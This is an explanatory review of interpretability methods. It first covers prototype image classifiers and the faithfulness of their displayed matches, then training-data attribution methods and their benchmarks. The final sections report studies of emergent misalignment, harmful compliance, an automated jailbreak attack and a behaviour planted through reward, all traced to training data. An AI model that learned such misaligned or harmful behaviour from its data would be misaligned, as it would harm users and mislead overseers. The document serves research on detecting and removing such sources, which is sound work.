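A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, then adds up the similarities to choose a label. Engineers can rerun and check the arithmetic behind its matches, which they can't do with a firearms examiner's judgment. It is harder to tell what a high similarity means, and whether the patches that users see show what the network compared.

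Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. Its explanations resemble those a birdwatcher might give, such as that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet first uses a convolutional neural network, which detects visual patterns layer by layer, to turn the 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a vector, or list of numbers, that roughly summarises one region of the photograph. The vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

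The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid, and users see it as a patch of a training image. ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance, d², between every prototype and each of the 49 cells by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. A small d² means the network represents the two regions in nearly the same way.

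A formula then turns distance into similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these scores:

| Squared distance (d²) | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

Distant vectors all score close to zero, while small differences between close vectors change the score a lot.

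For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the prototype matches some part of the picture. It multiplies each of these scores by a weight, adds them up for each species, and labels the picture with the species that has the highest total. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. After weighting, these and the other similarities gave the red-bellied woodpecker the highest total.

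The network learns its prototypes and its image encoding together. Training brings at least one region of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species and pushes all its regions away from the prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the vector of the nearest region in a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to part of a real picture. They proved that if this replacement moves the prototypes only slightly, it cannot change a correct prediction made by a wide enough margin. Finally, they adjust the weights so that a species' total depends mostly on its own prototypes.

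Networks with this design lose little accuracy. Chen and colleagues built six versions on different convolutional networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes. The prototype versions ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate.

### What the similarity score leaves out

The similarity score has no unit, and its maximum depends on ε, which the engineers choose. An exact match scores 9.21 if ε is 0.0001 and 11.51 if ε is ten times smaller. The distances also depend on how many numbers each vector holds and on how training arranged the vectors. A score of 4 may therefore mean quite different things in two networks.

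Scores from the same network are also easy to misread. The woodpecker's head scored about one and a half times as high as its wing, but if ε was 0.0001, the squared distance for the wing was about nine times that for the head.

The score also doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture matched. Two red heads could be close because both are red, both are round or both share something that people have no word for. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

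ProtoPNet keeps the best-matching of the 49 regions, so every prototype has a closest match in every picture, even a picture of a bus. The score may be low, but the software can still display the two patches side by side, and a viewer may look for a resemblance. Closed-set firearms tests had a similar weakness, because picking the closest candidate was enough to answer correctly.

### How a prototype becomes a visible patch

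People can't interpret a list of 128 numbers, so the software shows them a picture. It runs the prototype's source photograph through the network and enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

The enlargement is accurate only if each cell of the grid describes just the pixels beneath it. In a deep convolutional network, each cell also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the rectangle may be in the wrong place or too small. Researchers call this spatial misalignment. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests for it by altering the picture outside the rectangle. If the rectangle contains everything the network matched, the similarity should barely change.

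Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) ran a similar test in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, but drew the patches more carefully, by tracing the similarity score back through the network to the pixels that produced it. They added noise around each highlighted patch and measured how much the match changed. The results were mixed for all the networks they tested. ProtoPNet's matches depended on wider areas of the image than the patches showed.

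A patch may also be in the right place but show something other than the bird. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) describe a ProtoPNet in which five of the ten prototypes for the American goldfinch showed background. Chen and colleagues had also noticed background prototypes and proposed removing them automatically. They looked for prototypes whose nearest training patches came from several species, since sky or leaves can appear behind any bird.

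When Schlinge and colleagues tried this, it removed only about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and did not reliably remove the background ones. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take this as a sign that the removed prototypes had contributed to the classification, but the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs.

A background prototype can be an accurate explanation. If the network uses the water behind a gull to identify it, the prototype should show water, so that the overseer can see that the network may fail on a gull in a car park. Some background can also help the network. Lin and Wright added a training penalty for matching background, and accuracy was highest when the penalty allowed a moderate amount. A very strict penalty made the network worse, partly because it excluded useful features at the edge of the bird.

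Even a well-placed patch on the right object can be ambiguous, because a rectangle usually contains several things. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a network that estimates house prices from neighbourhood pictures. Each patch includes many elements of the scene, so a viewer cannot tell which of them the network associates with high prices. The survey warns of confirmation bias, since viewers may pick out the element they already expected to matter.

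### The image-compression experiment

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a displayed match explains a decision only if the network's measure of similarity corresponds to the viewer's judgment. They tested this using JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. They randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species in their dataset and heavily compressed all the photographs of those species. A dataset could acquire the same flaw by accident if its images came from different sources.

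The researchers trained three ProtoPNets on the altered collection. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. Only the photographs of the 100 compressed species differed between the two tests, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The networks had evidently learned to use compression traces as a clue to the species, but their explanations did not show this. In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, compressed photographs produced sensible-looking matches with high scores. The uncompressed versions looked almost the same to a person, but they scored far lower against the same prototypes, and other prototypes often ranked highest. A viewer might notice that a "cat" patch shows mostly sofa, but could not tell from a patch of wing that the compression mattered.

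This is strong evidence because the researchers had added the clue themselves. They also tried retraining the networks with about half of the training images compressed at random, so that compression was no longer a clue to the species. Accuracy was then about 75% to 78% on both kinds of test photograph, and the similarity scores became steadier, though the problem did not disappear. Developers would need to suspect compression already to use this remedy.

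Conversely, the network can treat two things as similar when they look nothing alike to a person. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that a prototype network could classify birds with 85% accuracy while displaying car prototypes.

### Why the matches still count for something

Prototype networks have one advantage over explanations that developers add afterwards. Many explanation methods search for image regions or training examples that seem to account for a finished classifier's output, but the classifier may never have used them. ProtoPNet chooses a label using only the similarities. If an engineer deleted the woodpecker-head prototype, the woodpecker's total would fall by exactly that prototype's score times its weight. Chen and colleagues make this advantage their main argument for the design.

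But the argument covers only the steps after the network has encoded the picture. The convolutional network that produces the vectors is as opaque as any other, and the reason two vectors are close is just as opaque. In the compression experiment, the similarities entered the computation exactly as Chen and colleagues describe, but the display failed because it could not show people what the similarities were based on. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they present their results as a call for caution.

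Prototypes can expose a network's reliance on a misleading clue if people can see that clue in the image. Elhadri and colleagues give the example of a network trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, coloured patches appeared only with benign lesions, and one of the network's prototypes for "benign" showed such a patch. A dermatologist who saw that prototype would have good reason to distrust the network's "benign" label.

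Later designs try to make the matches clearer. ProtoConcepts shows several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can look for what they have in common. If all the patches are striped but vary in colour, the prototype is more likely to represent stripes than a colour. The viewer still has to guess the shared property, because the explanation doesn't state it.

LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so its explanations can show that the colours matched, but it still combines shape and texture. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a rival design, points out that LucidPPN needs a separate model to find the parts of the object before it can align its prototypes with them. That model's mistakes could carry over into the explanations.

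PIP-Net can abstain when no prototype matches with confidence, so it does not have to label an image of something unfamiliar. It is also trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which discourages it from relying on superficial differences such as brightness.

A second model that handles both images and text could also describe the match, for instance as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this description reflects what the second model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used. They suggest a more direct test: changing one property of the input, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds.

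### How many matches explain a decision

Even when each displayed match is faithful, the displayed matches together may not account for the label, because ProtoPNet shows only a fixed number of the strongest matches, while the label depends on the weighted total of all matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how this can mislead.

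A network with five prototypes classifies pictures as either emperor penguins or royal penguins. For one picture, the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. An emperor penguin's yellow neck patch is second, with 3, and the other three prototypes score 2 or less. The weighted totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. If the display shows only the top match, it explains the result by the royal penguin's beak. But a second picture could have the same top match, with the same similarity, and also score 6 and 7 on the two emperor prototypes. The totals would then be 115 for royal and 137 for emperor, so the network would label this bird an emperor penguin even though the display would still show the royal penguin's beak.

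Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that are formally sufficient, meaning that the network would give the same label to every picture that fits the explanation. One algorithm builds such an explanation by listing prototypes from the strongest match down. At each step, it checks whether another label could win if each unlisted prototype could score anything up to the lowest score on the list. It stops when no other label could win.

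In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, then royal still wins by 95 to 81 in the worst case. The second prototype is evidence for the other species, but the explanation needs it to show how weak that evidence is.

Real networks can need far longer lists. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (*Beyond L2*, 2026) trained five kinds of prototype network on the 200 bird species and applied this method. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average to guarantee a label, PIP-Net needed 18, and the other three designs needed between 58 and 95. The number varied widely from picture to picture. For PIP-Net the standard deviation was 38, so some pictures needed many more than 18. Removing redundant prototypes after training would shorten the lists.

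The method took about a second per picture for both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. Soria and colleagues also tried methods that use the geometry of the vectors to set tighter limits on the unlisted scores. For ProtoPNet, one of these took about 41 minutes per picture on average and listed 1,349 pairs of image regions and prototypes. For two of the other designs, the geometric methods did not finish within the time limit on the bird pictures.

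An overseer could read through 18 matches, but hardly 314. ProtoPNet's usual display of a few matches is therefore better understood as a sample of the evidence than as the reason for the label. A sufficient list of matches guarantees what the network will answer, but that answer may be wrong, and the patches may not show what the vectors encode.

### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Researchers used to judge prototypes mostly by showing good-looking examples. Schlinge and colleagues instead applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (in which species share prototypes), using four image collections covering birds, other animals and cars. Among other tests, they checked whether changing the brightness, colour and sharpness of pictures altered the matches, and whether each prototype kept matching the same part of the bird.

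In ProtoPNet, an average bird picture activated about 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes, counting those that scored at least a tenth as high as the strongest one. For PIP-Net the figure was about 68. ProtoPNet is less complex than the first number suggests, because 99.3% of its final weights were close to zero, leaving about 14 prototypes with much influence on a typical species' total score. An overseer could check those 14, but would need to check many more to see why that species scored higher than the other 199.

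Within a single picture, a prototype often seemed to represent something coherent, such as a wing, but across the test pictures most prototypes matched several different parts of the bird. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others. Chen and colleagues had reported that the nearest patches to a prototype generally show the same thing. Both findings can be true, because Chen and colleagues looked at the closest patches in the whole collection, while Schlinge and colleagues looked at the strongest matches within each test picture, many of which are less close. An overseer will also see these weaker matches, so Schlinge and colleagues' test is more relevant to everyday use.

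These results may somewhat understate how well the designs can work. Schlinge and colleagues trained all the networks under a common setup, which gave PIP-Net, for example, a coarser grid than its designers had used. This setup lowered accuracy on birds and cars by about 5 to 10 percentage points compared with the original reports. They say they wanted to see whether the promised properties still hold when training is imperfect.

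Lin and Wright measure how well a set of prototypes covers the whole bird. Their Coverage score combines the share of prototypes that fall on a labelled body part with the share of body parts that have a prototype. Their Diversity score is lower when prototypes overlap or crowd onto a few parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.443 for Coverage and 0.152 for Diversity, each out of a maximum of 1. In one example, six of the ten prototypes for a species showed nearly the same wing pattern. A viewer could easily count these as six separate reasons for the label, when they are closer to one reason repeated. Lin and Wright's own design scored 0.596 and 0.427, and was also more accurate than ProtoPNet.

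Kim and Ha (2026) note in *Engram Memory Network* that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate prototypes, and they propose several measures. One uses software to estimate how similar two images look to people. This mainly measures plausibility, so a network that actually relied on compression traces could still score well.

Another of their measures uses a form of ground truth. They train a network on broad categories only, then check whether the prototypes it displays belong to the same narrower category as the input. A network trained only to tell animals from vehicles might justify the label "animal" for a picture of a frog by showing another frog, which counts as a success, or a horse, which does not. Kim and Ha suggest that this matters in medicine, where two subtypes of a cancer may share a label but differ in important ways. The measure tests whether the displayed example is relevant,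 but not whether it affected the label.

Kim and Ha also found that patch-matching networks, including ProtoPNet, give weaker explanations on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. In photographs used to identify bird species, parts such as heads and wings correspond from one picture to the next. When parts correspond less well, the displayed prototypes may have no clear relation to the input. Evidence from bird pictures may therefore make these networks look better than they would be on other data. Of the 53 papers Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 were about images.

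The survey reports that retraining the same design can produce quite different prototypes, because training is partly random. Two equally accurate networks could then give an image the same label, with different matches as the explanation. Each explanation might be faithful to its own network, but an overseer who has learned which prototypes to trust in one network would have to learn this again for the other.

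According to the survey, researchers disagree on how to judge the quality of these explanations. They regard tests with domain experts on real tasks as the best method, but rarely run them because of the cost. Elhadri and colleagues found no paper in their collection that tackled the problems of safety and practical use. Schlinge and colleagues, Lin and Wright, and Kim and Ha propose measures of properties that good prototypes should have, such as stability, variety or relevance. None of these measures is a false positive rate, so an overseer still cannot tell how often a displayed match is wrong.

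## Similar training examples as explanations of a model's output

Prototype networks choose a picture's label partly by comparing the picture with stored patches. Most AI models don't do this, but after a model produces an output, software can still search the model's training data and show the example that seems most relevant.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, defends the use of similar training examples as explanations, arguing that most models tend to give similar inputs the same label. This makes the displayed example likely to share the input's label, but it doesn't make the example likely to have contributed to that label. Hüllermeier also asks how similar the two cases must be. Suppose a rating system gives a mathematics journal a B and points to another B-rated journal with similar citation figures. The first journal's manager could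 reasonably ask whether the remaining difference is big enough to deserve an A.

### How a relevance metric chooses the example

A relevance metric is a formula that scores every training example against the input and output being explained. The software displays the example with the highest score. To compare examples, the software first turns each one into a vector, using either the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, or the model's internal state, such as the activity in the last layer before the output.

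For a query vector a and a training vector b, the three simplest metrics are:

- squared distance, which ProtoPNet also uses: d² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …
- dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …
- cosine: (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a · a

These formulas can choose different examples from the same data. Take the query (1, 0) and two training examples:

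| Training example | Squared distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| (5, 5) | 41 | 5 | 0.71 |

For the query (1, 0), the dot product ranks (5, 5) above (0.9, 0.1) because (5, 5) is longer, even though it points 45 degrees away from the query. Cosine divides out the length and ranks (0.9, 0.1) first, because it points almost the same way as the query. Distance gives the same ranking as cosine here, but the two can disagree. For example, the vector (10, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the query but a squared distance of 81. An overseer who sees only the top-ranked picture cannot tell which formula produced the ranking or how close the runner-up came.

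### Gradients and influence functions

Two examples can produce similar internal states even if training on one had no effect on how the model handles the other. Gradient-based metrics are meant to measure causation more directly, by estimating how each example changed the model's parameters.

A model's loss on an example measures how badly it does there. For a classifier this is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient, g, lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. One training step on an example z′ moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient for z′. This changes the loss on the query z by approximately

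−η g(z) · g(z′)

The gradient dot product scores a training example z′ by g(z) · g(z′), and the gradient cosine divides this by the lengths of both gradients. If the dot product is positive, training on z′ pushed the model towards the output it gave for z. The software treats the model's own output as the correct label for z, so it can also look for the sources of mistakes.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how much the loss on z would rise if developers had left z′ out of training. Retraining the model once for every example would cost far too much, so the estimate uses a formula instead. Apart from a constant, it is

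influence = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z′)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. Suppose a model has two parameters, and H has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss curves steeply in the first parameter, so when one example is dropped, the remaining data keep that parameter close to its old value. The loss is much flatter in the second parameter, which can therefore shift much more. If the query's gradient is (1, 1), a training example with gradient (1, 0) has an influence of 0.1, and one with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 10. The gradient dot product would score both examples 1.

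The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for language models. EK-FAC and TRAK are two common approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached an ideal minimum of a well-behaved loss. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this assumption rarely holds in modern deep learning.

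### Three minimal tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic comparison of these metrics in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They applied three tests to 14 metrics, using images, text and tables of measurements. They describe the tests as minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a metric, but passing all three does not prove that it works.

The model randomization test compares two rankings of the training examples, one made with a trained model and the other with a model whose parameters are random. The rank correlation between them is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A metric that gives nearly the same order for both models cannot be explaining what the trained model learned. Every metric on raw inputs failed, because these metrics don't use the model. Metrics that combined all the hidden layers also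 failed, because their correlations exceeded 0.7 on some of the data.

The identical class test checks whether the training example that a similarity metric scores highest has the label that the model gave the query. A metric fails, for example, if a picture of a dog scores highest when the model's output is "cat". For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained models to recognise only the groups. If cats and trucks were both in group A and the model labelled a cat "group A", the top-scoring example had to be another cat.

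| Metric | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The scores are average success rates. Gradient cosine did best on both of the later tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Influence functions did badly for the same reason that the dot product chose (5, 5). A few training examples had extremely long gradients, and influence functions selected them repeatedly, whatever the class of the query.

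Gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because its formula uses the training example's label. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. A prediction error is the model's list of probabilities minus the right answer. Suppose a model gives a query a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". With "cat" as the right answer, the error is (−0.2, 0.2). A training cat that the model rates 0.9 "cat" has the error (−0.1, 0.1), and the cosine between the errors is 1. A training dog that it rates 0.7 "dog" has the error (0.3, −0.3), and the cosine is −1. The formula therefore ranks training examples lower when their label differs from the class predicted for the query. The errors alone scored only about chance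 on the subclass test, so gradient cosine's 0.753 on that test must come from more than the label.

Hanawa and colleagues state that the class and subclass tests measure plausibility. Neither test can show that the displayed example caused the output. A program that picked a training picture at random from those with the predicted label would give worthless explanations, but it would pass the identical class test every time. It would also pass the randomization test, because its ranking would be different for a random model. The 0.372 for influence functions does not show that they miss causes either, since a training picture of a dog can affect a model's boundary between dogs and cats.

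### Tests with invented facts

To test whether a metric identifies causes, researchers need training examples whose effects they already know. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created such examples by teaching language models invented facts. In one task of their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, the model learns that a function with a made-up name always returns a particular value. In the other, it learns arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. No other text contains these facts, so if the model answers correctly, the documents that taught it the relevant fact must be responsible.

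The researchers then asked about each fact in wording that no training document used, and ranked all the documents with each attribution method. If 50 documents taught a fact, a method's recall was the share of those 50 that appeared in its top 50.

They made the task harder by adding redundancy, with the same fact taught in up to 50 differently worded documents, and by adding lexical distractors, which are documents written in the same format as the question but about some other function. The distractors are close non-matches in the forensic sense, since they look even more like the question than the true sources do but cannot have supplied the answer.

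TRAK's recall was about 0.9 when one document taught each fact, but it fell below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. With distractors, it was close to zero however many documents there were. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as redundancy increased. Every other gradient-based method, including gradient cosine, stayed below 0.35 on the function task, and no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. Representation similarity, which compares the model's final internal states, was weak throughout.

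A low false positive rate would hide this failure. With 50 facts and 50 documents for each, a recall below 0.1 means that more than 45 of the 50 documents TRAK selected were wrong. But 2,450 of the 2,500 documents were wrong for any given fact, so TRAK's false positive rate was only about 2%, not far from the rates in the firearms studies.

The best of the standard methods was BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. It did well because the invented function names appear in both the question and the right documents. Distractors copy the format of the question but not the name, so they caused far fewer errors. However, BM25 doesn't use the model at all, so it would retrieve the same documents even if the model had learned nothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future benchmarks need facts whose source documents can't be found just by matching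 words.

### What went wrong, and a repair

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to how standard methods score a document. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the standard score is an average over all of a document's tokens. Only a few tokens express the fact, so the irrelevant ones can outweigh them in the average.

The usual loss makes this worse. Yu and colleagues compare it with a loss based on the odds, −log[p / (1 − p)], and show that

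gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned a fact well confidently predicts the token that expresses it, so the usual score is weakest at the token that provides the evidence.

They therefore switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of the gradient dot product, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 before these changes. Averaging only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. One document from which the model had learned a sorting rule rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage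 points.

The repaired methods may not work this well elsewhere. The benchmark tests only single-token answers, and someone has to decide how many tokens to keep. With invented facts, researchers can see which number works best, but an overseer who doesn't know the true sources can't check this. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the new loss still helped a great deal, while keeping only the top tokens made little difference.

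### Look-alikes that teach the opposite

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested attribution methods on tasks closer to what a developer might want from them, including finding unsafe training examples. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe ones at the top, with 1 as a perfect score. They then added examples in which the assistant properly refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour.

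For a model with 8 billion parameters, representation similarity scored 0.989 without the refusals and 0.585 with them. LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Deleting whatever the attribution methods flagged would have removed many of the examples that teach a model to refuse.

The researchers defined the right answers in this task by labelling examples unsafe, not by showing that each one affected the model's behaviour. Adding the whole unsafe set made models behave less safely, but individual examples in it may have had little effect. The test is therefore better at detecting confusion between look-alikes than at measuring influence.

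Jiao and colleagues also tested whether methods could trace facts to their sources. Earlier tests had favoured word matching, so they changed names in the supporting documents, such as Microsoft to Google, to remove the word overlap. For the largest model, BM25 then found 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while representation similarity and gradient cosine each found about 63%. The invented-fact benchmark gives almost the reverse order. The two studies used different models, questions and documents, so both results can be right, but a success rate from one cannot be assumed to apply to the other. Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best across all tasks. When they used the methods to choose training data, gradient cosine took about 11 times as much computing as random selection and often did no better than methods that needed much less.

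### Whether the methods agree with one another

If several attribution methods pointed to the same examples, an overseer might have more confidence in all of them. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for such agreement among 12 methods. They fine-tuned 35 language models and had each method score 1,000 training documents. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words.

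The methods mostly agreed within families and rarely across them. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and text-comparison models. Even within the gradient family, the full rankings from influence functions were almost uncorrelated with those from simple gradient similarity.

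Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes methods for finding text the model has memorised word for word from methods for estimating how much an example influenced a behaviour. A document could have strongly influenced an answer without sharing a phrase with it. An overseer who is told only that something is "the most relevant training example" can't tell whether it was chosen for its matching text or its estimated influence.

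Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a party in a copyright dispute might run a dozen methods and report only one. Agreement between methods from the same family is weak protection, for the same reason that agreement between two similarly trained examiners is.

### Retraining without the cited examples

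The most direct way to check whether certain examples caused an output is to retrain the model without them and see whether the output changes. The comparison also needs a model retrained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because any removal may change the model a little. Training is also partly random, so one retraining of each kind may not be enough.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of single training examples by leaving an example out of one training step, completing the training as before and recording the change in the model's loss. They compared these true effects with the predictions of a standard method that follows the model's training step by step. For a small Llama language model, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Much of the error arose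 because the standard formula is based on a simpler training procedure than the one developers now use. Correcting the formula raised the correlations to between 0.28 and 0.67. For one image network with a high learning rate, the correlation was only 0.09 even with the corrected method.

An attribution method may therefore work well for one training run and fail for another run of the same kind of model. To tell which case applies, an overseer needs details of the training run, such as the learning rate, that a displayed example does not provide.

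Removing one example is a poor test of its influence when many examples contain the same information. If 50 documents state a fact, the model will probably still learn it from the other 49. Each document then has almost no influence by this measure, even though together they are the model's only source for the fact. Researchers therefore usually remove a group of examples. On the benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK lowered accuracy on the facts by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, with both changes, the figures were 30% and 46%.

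Retraining can also test explanations of style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on books from Project Gutenberg and used to continue sentences from them. The paper's method, DABGO, makes two versions of the model, one adjusted slightly towards the generated text and one slightly away from it, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between them. Retraining without the 20 to 100 passages that DABGO ranked highest raised the loss on the generated text more than retraining without the passages chosen by BM25 or two other methods. This supports DABGO, but the retraining test covered only four generated texts.

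In a test that needed less compute, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model a little further on the chosen passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On Wikipedia text, training on the single passage chosen by BM25 changed the probability more than training on the one chosen by DABGO. BM25 was much weaker for literary style, which makes sense because an author's style can recur in passages that share few distinctive words.

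### Tracing unsafe behaviour to training data

In 2026 several research groups used attribution to look for the sources of harmful behaviour and checked the results by retraining. Many studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful check in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Next, they retrained the model without a fifth of the examples, 12 times for each way of choosing which to remove. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the examples that EK-FAC scored as most influential lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential ones raised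 it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect.

The scores clearly contained information about cause that the harmfulness ratings lacked. But removing nearly 1,200 top-ranked examples lowered the rate by only five percentage points, so it would be wrong to show an overseer one of them as *the* reason for a harmful answer. A model trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Paulo and colleagues also found that the scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

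*Concept Influence* (2026) reports the results of training models on only the top-ranked examples, the opposite of removing them. Models trained on the top 10% to 20% could become substantially more "evil", according to an AI judge, than models trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from roughly 1% with the full dataset to around 10% with the selected examples. This shows that the selected examples are enough to produce the behaviour, while removing examples tests whether the model needs them.

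Attribution has also helped trace harmful behavior to data that no researcher had deliberately made harmful. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the language model OLMo 2 began complying with some harmful requests after training on examples of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers found the examples responsible using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the harmful compliance.

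In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in a popular training set by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe responses. The scoring took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% that scored highest and trained three small models on the rest. For one model, this lowered the success rate of an automated attack on its safety training from 47.7% to 37%. Using an AI judge of harmful content to remove the same share lowered it only to 47.3%. The gradient method also beat random removal on all three models.

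Reddy and colleagues found a surprising amount of routine material among the examples their method had removed, such as arithmetic word problems and solutions in which Python code had crashed. They suggest that direct answers to simple tasks might strengthen a habit of complying immediately, but stress that this is speculation. The retraining shows only that removing the whole group of nearly 190,000 examples helped, so a particular arithmetic problem in the group may have had no effect on safety.

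Outside researchers cannot retrain a model when only the company that built it has the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for web documents that strongly activate internal features linked to misalignment. The training data of the models it studies are not public, so it searches a substitute collection of web pages. A retrieved page may resemble something the model learned from, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the page was in the training data. This is like comparing a bullet with another gun of the same make and model as the suspect's.

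Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses, presents a further difficulty. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour by giving a model extra reward early in training whenever certain responses contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses made the model use the word less often in all three runs, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

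Standard attribution methods detected when the model was learning, but not which responses taught it the word. They appeared to find the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour. On two of the three runs, the control matched or beat the best attribution method. In this kind of training, the model learns from a group of responses only if their rewards differ, and the planted rewards created such differences. Among the steps where learning took place, the attribution methods did no better than chance. When Nautiyal scored individual responses and corrected for fluency, the results varied between runs.

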